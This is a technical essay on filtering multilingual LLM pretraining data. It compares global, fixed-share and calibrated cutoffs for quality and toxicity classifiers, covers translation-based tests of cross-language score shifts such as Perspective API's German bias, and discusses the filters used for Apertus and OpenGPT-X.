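| Adapted from DCLM | 40.87 | **45.28** | **53.44** |

DCLM is an English corpus whose classifier selects text that resembles answers to instructions. Sabolčec and colleagues couldn't include MuRating, a similar classifier for 17 languages, because its developers haven't released the code, weights or data.

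At every model size, filtering with any of the classifiers beat not filtering. The best classifier's lead over no filtering fell from 2.9 points at 1B to 1.3 at 3B and 0.6 at 8B. Much of that decline probably comes from the set-up, since the 8B model had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before any of the filtered text. The classifiers differed from one another by about half a point at most, and their order changed with model size, so the choice of classifier looks fairly unimportant. The results don't show which cutoff is best, because every filtered run used the top 10%.

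### Choosing the share

Messmer and colleagues took the 10% figure from DCLM's recipe for English data and checked it against 15% and 20% in Chinese, German and French. They ranked 26 results on each benchmark (13 set-ups at two training lengths), so a middling set-up would have an average rank of 13.5. Their best classifier had an average rank of 8.9 when it kept 10% of the data, 9.4 at 15% and 12.0 at 20%, while unfiltered data had an average rank of 18.6.

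A second classifier, trained on fewer trusted texts, showed the opposite pattern, ranking 12.0 when it kept 10% of documents, 11.7 at 15% and 11.4 at 20%. It favoured short documents, so its top 10% of documents contained less than 10% of the text, and keeping a higher share may have made up for that. This explanation didn't fit the other classifiers examined. The best share for one classifier isn't necessarily the best for another, even in the same languages.

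Turki and colleagues argue that builders should tune the share for each language. They trained one-billion-parameter models on 103 billion tokens, using their multilingual classifier with different shares. The table shows average accuracy in per cent. The last column shows how much the average changed when they trained a single-language classifier on a new random sample, which gives a rough idea of the noise.

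| Language | No classifier | Top 10% | Top 15% | Top 20% | Top 56% | Shift from a new sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 39.5 | 40.6 | **42.1** | – | – | 0.8 |
| Spanish | 36.4 | 38.6 | **39.0** | – | – | 0.8 |
| Chinese | 40.2 | **42.4** | 42.1 | – | – | 0.1 |
| Arabic | 37.1 | 37.0 | – | 37.1 | **37.6** | 0.3 |

About three quarters of the French gain from keeping 15% comes from two of the eight tests. Accuracy rose by 5.0 points on INCLUDE, which contains questions from regional exams, and by 3.6 points on XWinograd, a test of pronoun resolution. XWinograd has only 83 questions in French, so the gain there is three more correct answers. In Spanish, the gain of 0.4 points is half the shift from a new sample. Chinese scores were slightly lower at 15%. The results in these three languages give little reason to prefer either share.

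The Arabic results are better evidence. With the multilingual classifier, the loose filter gained about half a point over no filter, while the two stricter ones gained nothing. Stricter filtering also did worse with a classifier trained only on Arabic, where the score was 37.1% when keeping 56% of the data, 36.5% at 20% and 36.6% at 10%. The four drops from the loose filters to the stricter ones are between 0.4 and 0.6 points, larger than the shift from a new sample, but they are still small and each comes from a single training run.

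The Arabic experiment changed two things at once, however. If a language has N tokens and the filter keeps a share r of them, a training run of T tokens makes

T / (r N)

passes over the filtered text. Arabic had roughly 125 billion tokens, judging by the 70 billion that remained when Messmer and colleagues kept 56%. A run of 103 billion tokens makes about one and a half passes over that 56%, but about eight over the top 10%. In practice, Turki and colleagues copied the top 10% ten times and the top 20% five times. Their result shows that adding less highly rated documents was better than repeating the best ones that often. It doesn't show which share would win if there were enough Arabic text to avoid repetition.

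Keeping the same share of text in every language is therefore not necessarily optimal. A language with little text needs a larger share to fill a given training run, and the best share also depends on the classifier and the length of the run. Nobody has found a formula for it, and the differences between 10% and 15% are too small for single runs to show which is better. Copying the 10% figure is riskiest for smaller languages, where a strict filter leads to heavy repetition.

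### A global cutoff across six languages

Fan and Jaggi set their global cutoff of 3 to get high-quality multilingual text for a study of a different problem, how to choose documents during training. They used the classifier that Sabolčec and colleagues adapted from FineWeb-Edu. The cutoff kept 1.56% of documents overall, far less than the usual 10%, and reduced the pool from 2.27 trillion tokens to 39.1 billion.

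The filter kept 1.56% of documents overall, but Fan and Jaggi don't report how much of each language survived. Chinese supplies 27% of the documents in the pool. If the filter kept 0.5% of Chinese documents, it must have kept about 1.9% of the others, and Chinese would make up 9% of the filtered set. If it kept 3% of Chinese documents, it must have kept about 1% of the others, and Chinese would make up 52%.

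As a baseline, they trained a small model, with the architecture of their 124-million-parameter English model, directly on this filtered set. It scored 29.8% on INCLUDE and 27.3% on Global-MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 27.4% and 25.9% for a model trained on the unfiltered pool. Random guessing would score about 25% on both tests. The baseline was worse at predicting ordinary web text in the six languages. Its loss was 3.31, compared with 2.88 for the model trained on unfiltered data, which means it gave the correct next token a probability about 35% lower on average. A strict quality filter can be expected to have some effect of this kind, since it removes most ordinary web text from the training data.

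A global cutoff can produce useful training data, but the comparison doesn't show whether per-language cutoffs would have done better. The filter may also have helped partly by changing the language mix. The raw pool contains far more Chinese than any other language. Fan and Jaggi trained another model on unfiltered text with equal amounts of all six languages. That change alone raised the INCLUDE score from 27.4% to 28.8%, more than half of the gain from the filtered set, but left Global-MMLU unchanged. Without retention rates for each language, we can't separate the effect of better documents from that of a different mix.

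A simple, direct test would rank the documents in each language separately, keep the top 1.56% of each language, and train the same model on the result. None of the five teams whose classifiers or filters appear above has reported such a comparison. Four of the five are from one university, EPFL in Lausanne, and often share classifiers, data and benchmarks, so the evidence is narrower than the number of papers suggests.

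Experiments on what share of each language to keep provide some indirect evidence about global cutoffs. With the same classifier, every cutoff within a language keeps the top of the same ranking. If a global cutoff of 3 keeps 2% of Italian documents, it keeps the same documents as a rule that keeps the top 2%. A global cutoff is therefore one way of setting a share for each language, and the question is whether those shares are good.

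The choice between a global cutoff and per-language cutoffs depends on whether scores are comparable across languages. Sabolčec and colleagues found that their classifier gave lower scores in languages it hadn't been trained on, although it still separated encyclopedia-style text from ordinary web pages. A global cutoff could keep very little of the text in such a language, and the Arabic results suggest that this is harmful when the remaining text has to be repeated many times.

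### The language mix after filtering

Retention rates determine the language mix only if the builder trains on the filtered corpus without rebalancing the languages. Messmer and colleagues kept 10% of the Chinese data and 65% of the Danish, but they trained one model on 119 billion tokens each of Chinese, German, French, Arabic and Danish.

Multilingual models often do worse in a language than a model trained on that language alone. In this experiment, the five-language model did slightly worse in French than a French-only model that saw the same amount of French when the data was unfiltered, but slightly better when it was filtered. The other languages, except Chinese, followed the same pattern. Good filtering may therefore reduce the performance lost by combining languages, but these are small differences between single runs. Every language also had the same number of tokens, so the experiment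 doesn't show what happens when a cutoff shrinks one language's share of training.

Reweighting can repeat the documents that passed a filter, but it can't bring back those that the filter removed. A language that loses nearly all its text under a global cutoff could still make up a tenth of the training tokens, but only if its remaining documents were repeated many times.

*Apertus* preserved the crawl's language proportions. In each of the 20 languages that FineWeb2-HQ covers, it kept the top 33% of documents, or the top 10% for a stricter selection. In the remaining languages, which had no quality scores, it took a random sample of the same percentage. Sabolčec and colleagues also preserved the original proportions when they tested FineWeb2-HQ alongside unfiltered text in other languages.

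The random sample has a large effect on the mix of languages. Suppose the 20 languages supply 90% of a crawl and smaller languages supply the other 10%. If a builder keeps the top 33% of the 20 languages and everything in the smaller ones, the smaller languages rise to 25% of the corpus. If the builder keeps only the top 10% of the 20 languages, the smaller ones rise to 53%. Randomly sampling the smaller languages at the same rate keeps them at 10% in both cases.

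However, this discards two thirds or nine tenths of the text in the languages that already have the least, and the remaining documents are no better on average. That is reasonable if the builder wants the model to reflect the crawl, but a builder who thinks the web already underrepresents these languages would do better to keep all their text and accept a different mix of languages. Builders can also use the newer classifiers that cover 100 or more languages to keep the best third instead of a random third, provided that the classifiers rank documents well in those languages.

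Preserving the crawl's proportions also changes the argument for giving smaller languages a larger share. Each language then gets training tokens in proportion to its text, and a fixed-share cutoff reduces every language's text by the same factor. The number of passes is the same for all of them:

T / (r N_total)

where N_total is the number of tokens in the whole crawl. Arabic text would repeat no more often than Chinese text, so the problem that Turki and colleagues met in Arabic would not arise for Arabic in particular. It returns as soon as the builder gives Arabic extra weight. Doubling its weight doubles the number of passes over its text, and keeping twice the share of Arabic documents brings the number back down.

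## Testing whether a score means the same in two languages

Suppose a harm filter gives German web pages higher toxicity scores, on average, than Italian ones. If German pages really contain more abuse, the same cutoff suits both languages. If the classifier scores the same remark higher in German than in Italian, German needs a higher cutoff. The scores alone can't show which is true, so the filter's builder needs a separate test.

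### Content, shift and noise

The score of document x in language l can be written as a sum:

s(x) = c(x) + b_l + e(x)

The first term, c(x), is the content, defined as the average score the classifier would give the same content in English. The second, b_l, is the score shift, assumed here to be the same for every document in language l. It is zero for English by definition. The last term, e(x), is noise from incidental wording, and it averages zero in each language. Because c(x) includes the classifier's errors in English, such as scoring sarcasm wrongly, the model describes consistency between languages, not accuracy.

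Averaging over many documents removes the noise:

mean score in l − mean score in English = (mean content in l − mean content in English) + b_l

The builder can observe how much scores in language l differ from scores in English, but not how much of that difference comes from content and how much from b_l, the shift in score due to language alone. To treat equal content equally, the cutoff in language l should be t + b_l, where t is the English cutoff. A global cutoff uses t for every language, which is correct only if the shift is zero, so using one amounts to assuming that every difference in scores is a difference in content. A fixed-share cutoff keeps the same fraction of documents in each language, so it moves with the scores, and using one amounts to assuming that every difference is shift.

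In the invented languages below, scores average 0.10 higher than in English, and the distributions have the same shape.

| Language | Extra content | Score shift | Correct change to the cutoff | Change under a global cutoff | Change under a fixed-share cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.10 |
| N | 0 | 0.10 | +0.10 | 0 | +0.10 |
| P | 0.05 | 0.05 | +0.05 | 0 | +0.10 |

The global cutoff is right for M, the fixed-share cutoff is right for N, and both are wrong for P.

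Noise can also make the same cutoff remove a larger share of documents in one language than in another. Suppose the content is the same in two languages and there is no shift, but the classifier is less precise in the second, so its scores there have a standard deviation of 1.2 instead of 1. A harm filter with a cutoff two units above the average removes 2.3% of the documents in the first language and 4.8% in the second.

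### Scoring the same documents twice

Translation offers a way to hold content roughly constant. To compare languages A and B, a builder can:

1. Draw a random sample of documents written in A.
2. Translate each one into B.
3. Score both versions with the same classifier.
4. Subtract the B score from the A score for each document, and take the median or mean of the differences.
5. Repeat the test with documents written in B and translated into A, again subtracting the B score from the A score.

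The last step is there because translation can soften a text. If a program replaces a swear word with a milder one, the translation scores lower even without a shift. Let m be the amount that translation takes off the score, and assume it is the same in both directions. Then the average differences are

documents written in A: (b_A − b_B) + m

documents written in B: (b_A − b_B) − m

The shift between the languages is the average of the two results, and the softening from translation is half the gap between them. For example, results of +0.10 and +0.04 would mean a shift of 0.07 and a softening of 0.03. If translation softens more in one direction than the other, the estimated shift is off by half the difference.

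Translation can soften toxic text. In *From One to Many*, Pozzobon, Lewis and colleagues (2024) translated 1,000 toxic English comments into other languages and scored them with Perspective API, a toxicity classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. The scores fell in every language except Portuguese. When the team translated the comments back into English, most scores fell further, although some of the toxicity lost in Russian returned. The originals and the back-translated comments are both in English, so the lower scores of the back-translated comments must come from translation, not from a difference in how the classifier scores each language.

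Evidence from translation in the other direction helps explain the Portuguese exception. An earlier study by Kobellarz and Silva, which Pozzobon and colleagues cite, found that Portuguese comments scored lower for toxicity after translation into English. Softening in translation could explain that result, but not why English comments didn't score lower after translation into Portuguese. The most likely reason is that Perspective scored Portuguese higher than English for the same content.

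### Perspective API and German

Perspective gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments, but language model developers adopted it too. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, sorted 223 papers by how they used it and found 29 that filtered training data for language models.

*Toxic Bias* (Nogara, Pierri and colleagues, 2024) is the most thorough test of a shift in Perspective's scores between languages. Its first dataset has about 2.7 million tweets from 11 European countries, posted between 2018 and 2021. The median toxicity score was 0.075 in Germany, Austria and Switzerland and 0.023 in the other countries. A second dataset has tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. The median was 0.132 for the 1.2 million tweets in German and 0.026 for the 1.5 million in Italian.

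The German tweets might have scored higher than the Italian ones because German speakers were ruder. To test this, the team machine-translated the vaccine tweets into English and compared the scores of originals and translations in random samples of 10,000. The German originals scored higher than their translations, with a median difference of +0.085. For Italian, the median difference was within about 0.01 of zero. Medians don't add exactly, but a shift of roughly 0.09 between German and Italian would account for most of the 0.106 gap between the two collections.

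They also repeated the test with 10,000 Italian tweets translated into both German and English. Because both versions were machine translations, softening should largely have cancelled out. They describe the results as similar but don't give figures.

At Jigsaw's recommended cutoff of 0.7, a filter would have removed about ten times as many of the sampled tweets in German as in English translation. Across all the cutoffs tested, the median increase from English to German was about 430%. These ratios are less certain than the shift itself because they compare original German with translated English, and softening in translation probably matters most for the few very abusive tweets near a high cutoff. The Italian comparison only partly addresses this concern, because a median describes ordinary tweets.

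The German scores also repeat in a way that suggests a fault in the German model. Ten values, identical to eight decimal places, made up more than 10% of all German scores. Nogara and colleagues found no such repetition in other languages. They tested whether letters such as ä and ü or particular words caused it, but neither explained it. The repeated values also appeared in German Wikipedia summaries, which scored higher than English ones, but not in Arabic, Chinese or Japanese summaries. Such ties are a problem for any cutoff, because moving it slightly past a common value adds or removes many documents at once.

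The team collected the scores for the first set of tweets in September 2022 and the rest between September and December 2023. The German pile-ups appear in both batches, so the fault probably lasted at least a year. Jigsaw may have fixed it since. Hartmann and colleagues report that the company retrained its models without version numbers or a public list of changes. They cite one case in which rescoring a standard set of English prompts with a later version cut the number labelled toxic by 49%.

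According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, Perspective will stay in service until 31 December 2026, and the company won't help users move to a replacement. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the test. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets, but an archive can't score new translations. Nogara and colleagues didn't test any other classifier, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the shift is in current harm filters, and a builder has to run the test on the classifier they plan to use.

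### Why subtracting a constant may not work

If the shift were the same for every document, a builder could subtract it from each German score and then use the English cutoff. This correction fails when the shift grows with the score. Suppose a classifier scores documents in language Q at 1.4 times what it would give the same content in English. A typical document scores 0.14 instead of 0.10, so the median difference is 0.04.

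Now the builder subtracts 0.04 from every score in Q and removes documents at 0.7 or above. A document that would score 0.55 in English scores 0.77 in Q, or 0.73 after the correction, so the filter removes it. The filter wrongly removes every document with an English-equivalent score between about 0.53 and 0.7. The correct cutoff for the raw scores in Q is 0.98. To find it, the builder needs translated pairs near the cutoff, but a random sample may contain very few of them.

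Perspective's German scores seem to have had this problem. Nogara and colleagues grouped tweets by their German score and found that the gap between the German and English scores widened as the German score rose, with a correlation of 0.9.

Some of that correlation, however, comes from how the gap is calculated. The gap is the German score minus the English one, so a tweet that gets a high German score by chance also gets a larger gap. If the German scores were unrelated to the English ones but had twice the standard deviation, the correlation would still be about 0.9. Grouping the tweets by the average of their two scores would have been a fairer check.

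The removal figures are better evidence. With a constant shift of 0.085, a cutoff of 0.7 would remove ten times as many German tweets as English translations only if ten times as many translations scored above 0.615 as above 0.7. Such a steep drop would be surprising, so the gap was probably much wider near the cutoff than at the median for at least some tweets, because the shift grew with the score, the German scores were noisier or the translations softened the tweets. Subtracting 0.085 from the German scores wouldn't correct any of these problems.

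Shifts can also depend on the topic. Pozzobon and colleagues translated 50 plainly hateful English sentences into five languages and checked the Portuguese translations by hand. Average scores were higher in German and Portuguese, and 34 of the 50 sentences scored higher in Portuguese than in English. But a call to get rid of all Hindus scored much lower in Portuguese (0.28) than in English (0.74), while a sentence telling gay people to keep out scored 0.80 in Portuguese and 0.47 in English. With a global cutoff of 0.7, a filter would remove the first sentence only in English and the second only in Portuguese.

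The model above would count these topic effects as noise, although they aren't random. A classifier could have an average shift of zero between two languages and still be much stricter about one group in one language than in the other. Paired differences for a value filter are therefore worth calculating by topic as well as overall. Scores weren't comparable across languages, so Pozzobon and colleagues measured the percentage by which their methods reduced toxicity within each language.

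Shifts can also make a filter too lenient. Hartmann and colleagues cite a finding that Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. This is only one word, but almost any global cutoff would have caught it in English and missed it in Hindi.

### Signs of shift in quality classifiers

Recent quality classifiers also show signs of shift, though no paired test of them is as direct as the German one. Sabolčec and colleagues trained their classifier to match the English scores of translated documents, which pushes b_l towards zero in every language in the training set. They translated into English rather than out of it because this kept the documents typical of each language's web and because the translation models they tried worked better in that direction.

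For languages outside the training set, nothing pushes the shift towards zero. The lower scores reported earlier for those languages came from a test by Sabolčec and colleagues. They had a language model write encyclopedia-style articles from the same list of titles in eight languages, including Danish, Kazakh and Basque. They then scored the articles and ordinary web pages with versions of the classifier trained on different numbers of languages. Versions trained on more languages separated the articles from the web pages better.

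The language model may write worse articles in Basque than in English, which would be a real difference in content. But every version of the classifier scored the same articles, so weak writing can't explain a difference between versions. A shift more naturally explains the lower scores.

The French experiment by Turki and colleagues is less direct. The table gives the score at which the top 10% begins for the Nordic-trained classifier and two others.

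| Classifier's training languages | Start of the top 10% in French |
|---|---|
| French | 0.045 |
| Six Romance languages, including French | 0.048 |
| Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic | 0.027 |

All the pages were French, so their content can't explain the lower figure for the Nordic-trained classifier. Applying the French classifier's cutoff of 0.045 to the Nordic-trained classifier's scores would keep less than 10% of the pages. But the table doesn't measure a score shift, which is a difference between languages under one classifier, because it compares three classifiers on French alone. Scoring Danish pages and their French translations with the Nordic-trained classifier would measure its shift directly.

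### Why a good ranking doesn't justify a global cutoff

The Nordic-trained classifier's ranking of French pages had a Spearman correlation of 0.88 with the French classifier's, where 1 means an identical order. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the pages, not their scores. Sabolčec and colleagues also found that their classifier's scores correlated positively with language models' ratings in nearly all of the languages they checked, including some outside its training set.

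A high rank correlation between a classifier's scores in two languages doesn't show that the same cutoff will work in both, because halving every score in one language leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose five documents score 1, 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 in English, and their perfect translations into language R score 0.5, 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 2. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but a global cutoff of 3 keeps three of the documents in English and none in R.

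A high rank correlation supports ranking documents within a language and keeping the best of them. But it isn't enough to determine how many documents in R are as good as the top tenth of English documents. The builder needs the paired differences or labelled documents in both languages for that.

Even for ranking, a correlation over all documents can overstate how well two sets of scores agree on which documents to keep. Quality filters keep only a small share of documents, those with the highest scores, while the correlation also reflects agreement about the order of the many documents that no filter would keep. If two sets of scores followed a joint normal distribution with a rank correlation of 0.88, their top tenths would share only about two thirds of their documents. The real overlap could be higher or lower, and the French benchmark results suggest that the disagreements did little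 harm in that language.

### Where translated pairs can mislead

The test needs a good translator, and low-resource languages often lack one. A mangled translation may lose an insult or get a low score from a quality classifier. A fluent translator can also tidy up a badly written page, which raises its quality score. Sabolčec and colleagues told their translation model to preserve typos, style and formatting, presumably to limit this.

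Text length can also distort the comparison. Hartmann and colleagues note that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters. That is enough for a typical tweet, but if a long article becomes wordier in translation, the classifier processes less of the article's content in the translation than in the original. Any classifier with an input limit has this weakness, so it is safer to test with passages that fit within the limit in both languages.

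Even an accurate translation tends to read differently from native writing. Perspective's developers had translated much of their non-English training data from English, and Pozzobon and colleagues suspect that the classifier therefore handled translated text better than native text. If so, a test that starts from English documents could find almost no shift in a language where the classifier misjudges ordinary native writing. Starting from native documents in each language would help expose the problem, but it wouldn't fully separate this effect from softening.

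Value filters pose a more basic difficulty, because the moral meaning of a text can change with its readers. A joke about the Thai king may seem harmless to most English readers and deeply offensive to many Thai ones. If a classifier scores the Thai version higher, the test records a shift, but the higher score may reflect how Thai readers would take the joke. Reclaimed slurs cause a similar problem, since a slur used among friends may have no friendly equivalent in the other language. Hartmann and colleagues argue that toxicity depends on the speaker, the target and the reader, and Perspective received no information about any of them.

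A partial remedy is to have native speakers rate both versions. If Thai readers find the Thai version more offensive by about as much as the scores differ, the classifier matches their judgment and needs little correction. If they don't, the difference looks more like a shift in the scores. The ratings still depend on which Thai readers the builder asks, since a monarchist and a student protester may well disagree about the joke.

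## Setting cutoffs for filters that remove harmful text

After measuring how a harm classifier's scores shift between languages, a builder still has to decide which quantity the cutoffs should equalize across them. Benchmark scores guide this choice for quality filters but are little help for harm filters, because they don't measure how much abuse a model has learned and are unlikely to change much if a filter wrongly removes a few per cent of a language's pages. The choice therefore rests mainly on arithmetic and on a judgment about which errors matter most.

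### Three languages under three rules

This example uses three new invented languages, A, B and C, and a harm classifier. The classifier's scores are normally distributed within each group of documents, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless documents and 3 for harmful ones. In language A, 5% of documents are harmful. Language B has the same percentage, but the classifier scores every document in it one point higher. Language C has no such shift, and 1% of its documents are harmful.

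With a global cutoff of 2, the filter removes 2.3% of A's harmless documents and 84% of its harmful ones, which together make up 6.4% of A's documents. Harmless documents in B have an average score of 1, so the cutoff is only one standard deviation above their mean and 15.9% of them exceed it. In total, the filter removes 20.0% of B's documents and 3.1% of C's.

The table compares this with a fixed-share cutoff that removes the top 5% in each language, and with calibrated cutoffs that give every language a false positive rate of 2.3%.

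| Rule | Language | Cutoff | Documents removed | Harmless documents removed | Harmful documents removed | Harmless share of what is removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | A | 2 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 84% | 34% |
| Global | B | 2 | 20.0% | 15.9% | 98% | 76% |
| Global | C | 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 84% | 73% |
| Fixed-share | A | 2.26 | 5% | 1.2% | 77% | 23% |
| Fixed-share | B | 3.26 | 5% | 1.2% | 77% | 23% |
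| Fixed-share | C | 1.73 | 5% | 4.1% | 90% | 82% |
| Calibrated | A | 2 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 84% | 34% |
| Calibrated | B | 3 | 6.4% | 2.3% | 84% | 34% |
| Calibrated | C | 2 | 3.1% | 2.3% | 84% | 73% |

The global cutoff removes three times as much text from language B as from language A, although the two contain the same amount of harmful text. The fixed-share cutoff corrects this completely, because the shift doesn't change the order of documents within B. But language C has too few harmful documents to fill a 5% quota, so its cutoff drops to 1.73 and about 82% of what the filter removes from C is harmless.

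The calibrated cutoffs remove the same amount from A and B and half as much from C. Even so, 73% of the documents removed from C are harmless, because C has 99 harmless documents for every harmful one. When harmful documents are rare, most of what a filter removes can be harmless even if it removes only a small share of the harmless documents.

None of the rules leaves the same share of harmful documents in all three languages. With calibrated cutoffs, 0.85% of the remaining documents in A and B are harmful, compared with 0.16% in C. With the fixed-share cutoff, 1.2% are harmful in A and B and 0.11% in C.

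### Why equal shares conflict with equal error rates

The conflict doesn't depend on the numbers in the example. For language l, let R_l be the removal rate (one minus the retention rate), π_l the base rate of harm, d_l the detection rate, meaning the share of harmful documents that the filter removes, and α_l the false positive rate. Then

R_l = π_l d_l + (1 − π_l) α_l

If A and C have the same detection rate d and the same false positive rate α, subtracting one equation from the other gives

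R_A − R_C = (π_A − π_C)(d − α)

The right-hand side is zero only if the base rates are equal or if d = α. If d = α, the filter is useless because it removes harmless and harmful documents at the same rate. With any useful filter, equal error rates mean that the language with a larger share of harmful text loses a larger share of its text. In the example, the difference is 0.04 × (0.841 − 0.023), or 3.3 percentage points, which is the gap between 6.4% and 3.1%.

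A builder might give up on equal detection rates and ask only for equal removal rates and equal false positive rates. That requires

π_A (d_A − α) = π_C (d_C − α)

Harmful documents are five times as common in A as in C, so for the percentages to match, the gap between the filter's detection rate and its false positive rate would have to be five times as large in C as in A. With a detection rate of 84% in A, the filter would need a rate of over 400% in C, which is impossible. The percentages can match only if the filter catches less than about 22% of the harmful documents in A, and no builder would choose a worse filter in A for that purpose.

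### Arguments over each rule

The moral case for a global cutoff is that a call to kill members of a minority is as harmful in Polish as in Portuguese. A builder who lets more such text through in one language gives that language's speakers a worse model. A single published cutoff is also easy to check and rules out undisclosed exceptions.

This is a good argument for one standard of harm, but a global cutoff applies one standard only if scores are comparable across languages. In the example, judging A and B by the same standard requires a cutoff of 3 in B. Applying one standard everywhere therefore means using different cutoffs wherever the classifier's scores shift, as Perspective's did in German.

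A fixed-share cutoff, which removes the same percentage of each language's text, needs no labels and limits the damage a bad classifier can do. If a language's scores are shifted or stretched, the cutoff still removes the same documents, as long as the scores rank them correctly. Even if the scores were random, a 5% cutoff would remove only 5% of each language's text, spread evenly over every kind of writing. With a global cutoff, a builder who hasn't checked for shifted scores could lose a fifth of a language's text without noticing.

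A cutoff that removes a fixed share of text from each language ignores differences in how common harmful text is. Builders can correct for this by matching the share removed to each language's base rate of harmful text. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of toxicity in online comments, takes this approach with collections of comments, setting every classifier's cutoff so that the share flagged in each collection equals the share labeled toxic in the reference data.

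In the example, this rule would remove 5% of A and B but only 1% of C. The harmless share of the documents removed from C would fall from 82% to 37%, but the filter would catch 63% of C's harmful documents instead of 90%. The number of harmless documents removed would equal the number of harmful ones kept. The builder would need a labelled sample to estimate each base rate, which is hard when harmful documents are rare. A random sample of 1,000 documents from C would contain about ten harmful ones, give or take three.

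Calibrated cutoffs keep the filter from removing a larger share of ordinary writing in one language than in another. The builder doesn't need to know how common harmful text is in each language, because the false positive rate depends only on harmless documents. Setting the cutoffs requires a sample of harmless text in each language, but no harmful examples.

But cutoffs that give each language the same false positive rate can treat equally doubtful documents differently. In the example, a score of exactly 2 is 4.5 times as common among harmful documents as among harmless ones. A document with that score has a 19% chance of being harmful in A and a 4% chance in C. To remove only documents with at least a 19% chance of being harmful, a builder would raise C's cutoff to 2.55. The filter would then remove 0.5% of C's harmless documents and 67% of its harmful ones. This rule is better than equal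 false positive rates if wrongly removing a document is equally bad in both languages, and so is wrongly keeping one.

Calibration also depends on who decides what counts as harmless. If one team labels every language with the same guidelines, the cutoffs apply that team's standard everywhere, whereas local raters following their own judgment produce cutoffs that apply a different standard in each language, even though the measured false positive rates are equal. I think builders should publish their labeling guidelines along with the false positive rate, because the rate is hard to interpret without them.

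### Apertus and the top 5% in nine languages

To filter training data for the Apertus models, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, 2025) trained a separate toxicity classifier for each of nine languages: English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese. They removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language.

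Ranking was sensible because the team trained each classifier on equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic texts, so its score isn't the chance that a web page is toxic. If the classifier is well calibrated on that balanced data, a score of 0.9 means the odds that a training text is toxic are nine to one. If only 1% of web pages are toxic, the odds for a page with the same score are one to eleven, or a chance of about 8%. A conventional cutoff such as 0.5 could therefore remove a lot of harmless text.

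The top 5% may not contain the same kinds of text in every language. Most of the labels came from ToxicCommons, a dataset that Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) compiled from digitised public-domain books and newspapers in *Toxicity of the Commons*. Llama 3.1 rated each text from 0 to 3 on five dimensions: bias about race or origin, about gender or sexuality, about religion and about disability, plus violence and abuse. Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted a text as toxic if its total score was above zero.

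That definition is broad, particularly for violence. Arnett and colleagues found that Llama was very sensitive to any description of violent events. In the sample they used to train their own classifier, about half the texts had a total score above zero, and 36% had a violence score above zero, so violence contributed to the total for roughly seven in ten of the texts rated toxic. If the Apertus training sets had a similar mix, the classifiers probably give high scores to war reporting and crime news as well as to hate speech.

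ToxicCommons contains no Chinese, so the Apertus team used a Chinese dataset labelled for sexuality-related toxicity instead. The Chinese filter therefore probably removes more sexist comments and less war reporting than the Polish one, even though the fixed-share cutoff removes the same share of text in both languages.

The team filtered 20 languages besides English for quality, but only English and eight of these also had a toxicity filter. The other 12, including Russian, Arabic and Vietnamese, had only a quality filter, and nearly 1,800 more languages had neither. Random sampling kept these smaller languages in proportion, but it removed harmful and harmless text alike, so it didn't reduce the share of harmful text.

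For the smallest languages, leaving the text unfiltered is easy to defend. Nobody has the labels to train or check a classifier, and a poor one would mostly remove harmless documents from an already tiny corpus. In many of these languages, most of the text comes from Bible and Wikipedia sites, so abuse is probably rare, and a classifier sensitive to violence might remove parts of the Old Testament.

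The argument is weaker for Russian and Arabic, which have plenty of forums and comment sections. A quality filter may remove some of the abuse there, but it isn't designed to. Speakers of these languages avoid losing text to false positives, but their model learns from whatever abuse is left.

The team also exempted two English datasets, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, from the toxicity filter, reasoning that the selection of educational pages had already filtered them. FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion of the 15 trillion training tokens, and the toxicity-filtered English collection was added only after that. The 5% cutoff, though the same in all nine languages, therefore applied to a different fraction of the training text in English than in the other eight.

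### A global perplexity cutoff in OpenGPT-X

OpenGPT-X, a project based in Germany, aimed to build open models for the major European languages. *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024) describes a filter for adult content based on harmful perplexity, which measures how poorly a small language model trained on adult pages predicts a new page. A low perplexity means that the page resembles the adult ones, and the filter removed any page that scored below 5. The paper gives only this value and mentions no exceptions for individual languages, so the cutoff was apparently global.

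The meaning of a perplexity of 5 depends heavily on the model that computes it. Jansen, Tong and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexed by Quality*, developed the method on English pages. They first trained a model on 2,634 adult pages, tried 100 cutoffs and got the best results at 2,906. With a model trained on nine times as many pages (23,702), the best cutoff fell by a factor of more than 200, to 13.51, although the test pages had also changed.

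OpenGPT-X computed its scores with software from OSCAR, a web corpus in about 150 languages. The scoring wasn't limited to English, since a sample record in the documentation for OSCAR (2023) lists a harmful perplexity of about 4,063 for a French page. Jansen and colleagues had suggested training a separate model for each language. If OpenGPT-X did this, the models would have been trained on very different amounts of adult text, and a cutoff of 5 would be much more lenient in some languages than in others. If it used one English model for all languages, adult pages in other languages would score far above 5 because they differ from the model's training text.

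In both cases, if the filter fails, it will probably let harmful pages through. When a perplexity filter based on Wikipedia fails, it marks ordinary pages as bad, because a poorly trained model gives them high perplexity. A global cutoff on harmful perplexity is therefore unlikely to remove nearly all the text in a small language, but it may remove almost none of the harmful pages.

The filter may not catch much harmful text in English either. When Jansen and colleagues applied their larger model to a gigabyte of English text, a cutoff of 4.22 flagged 0.49% of documents and a cutoff of 5.31 flagged 0.79%. They also tested a more inclusive cutoff of 13.51 on two English files in which some pages were already labelled as adult content. It caught all 28 labelled pages in a file that had supplied training text, but only 4 of 31 in a file that hadn't. It also flagged another 1,225 pages in the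 second file, but those pages had no human labels, so we can't tell how many were harmful.

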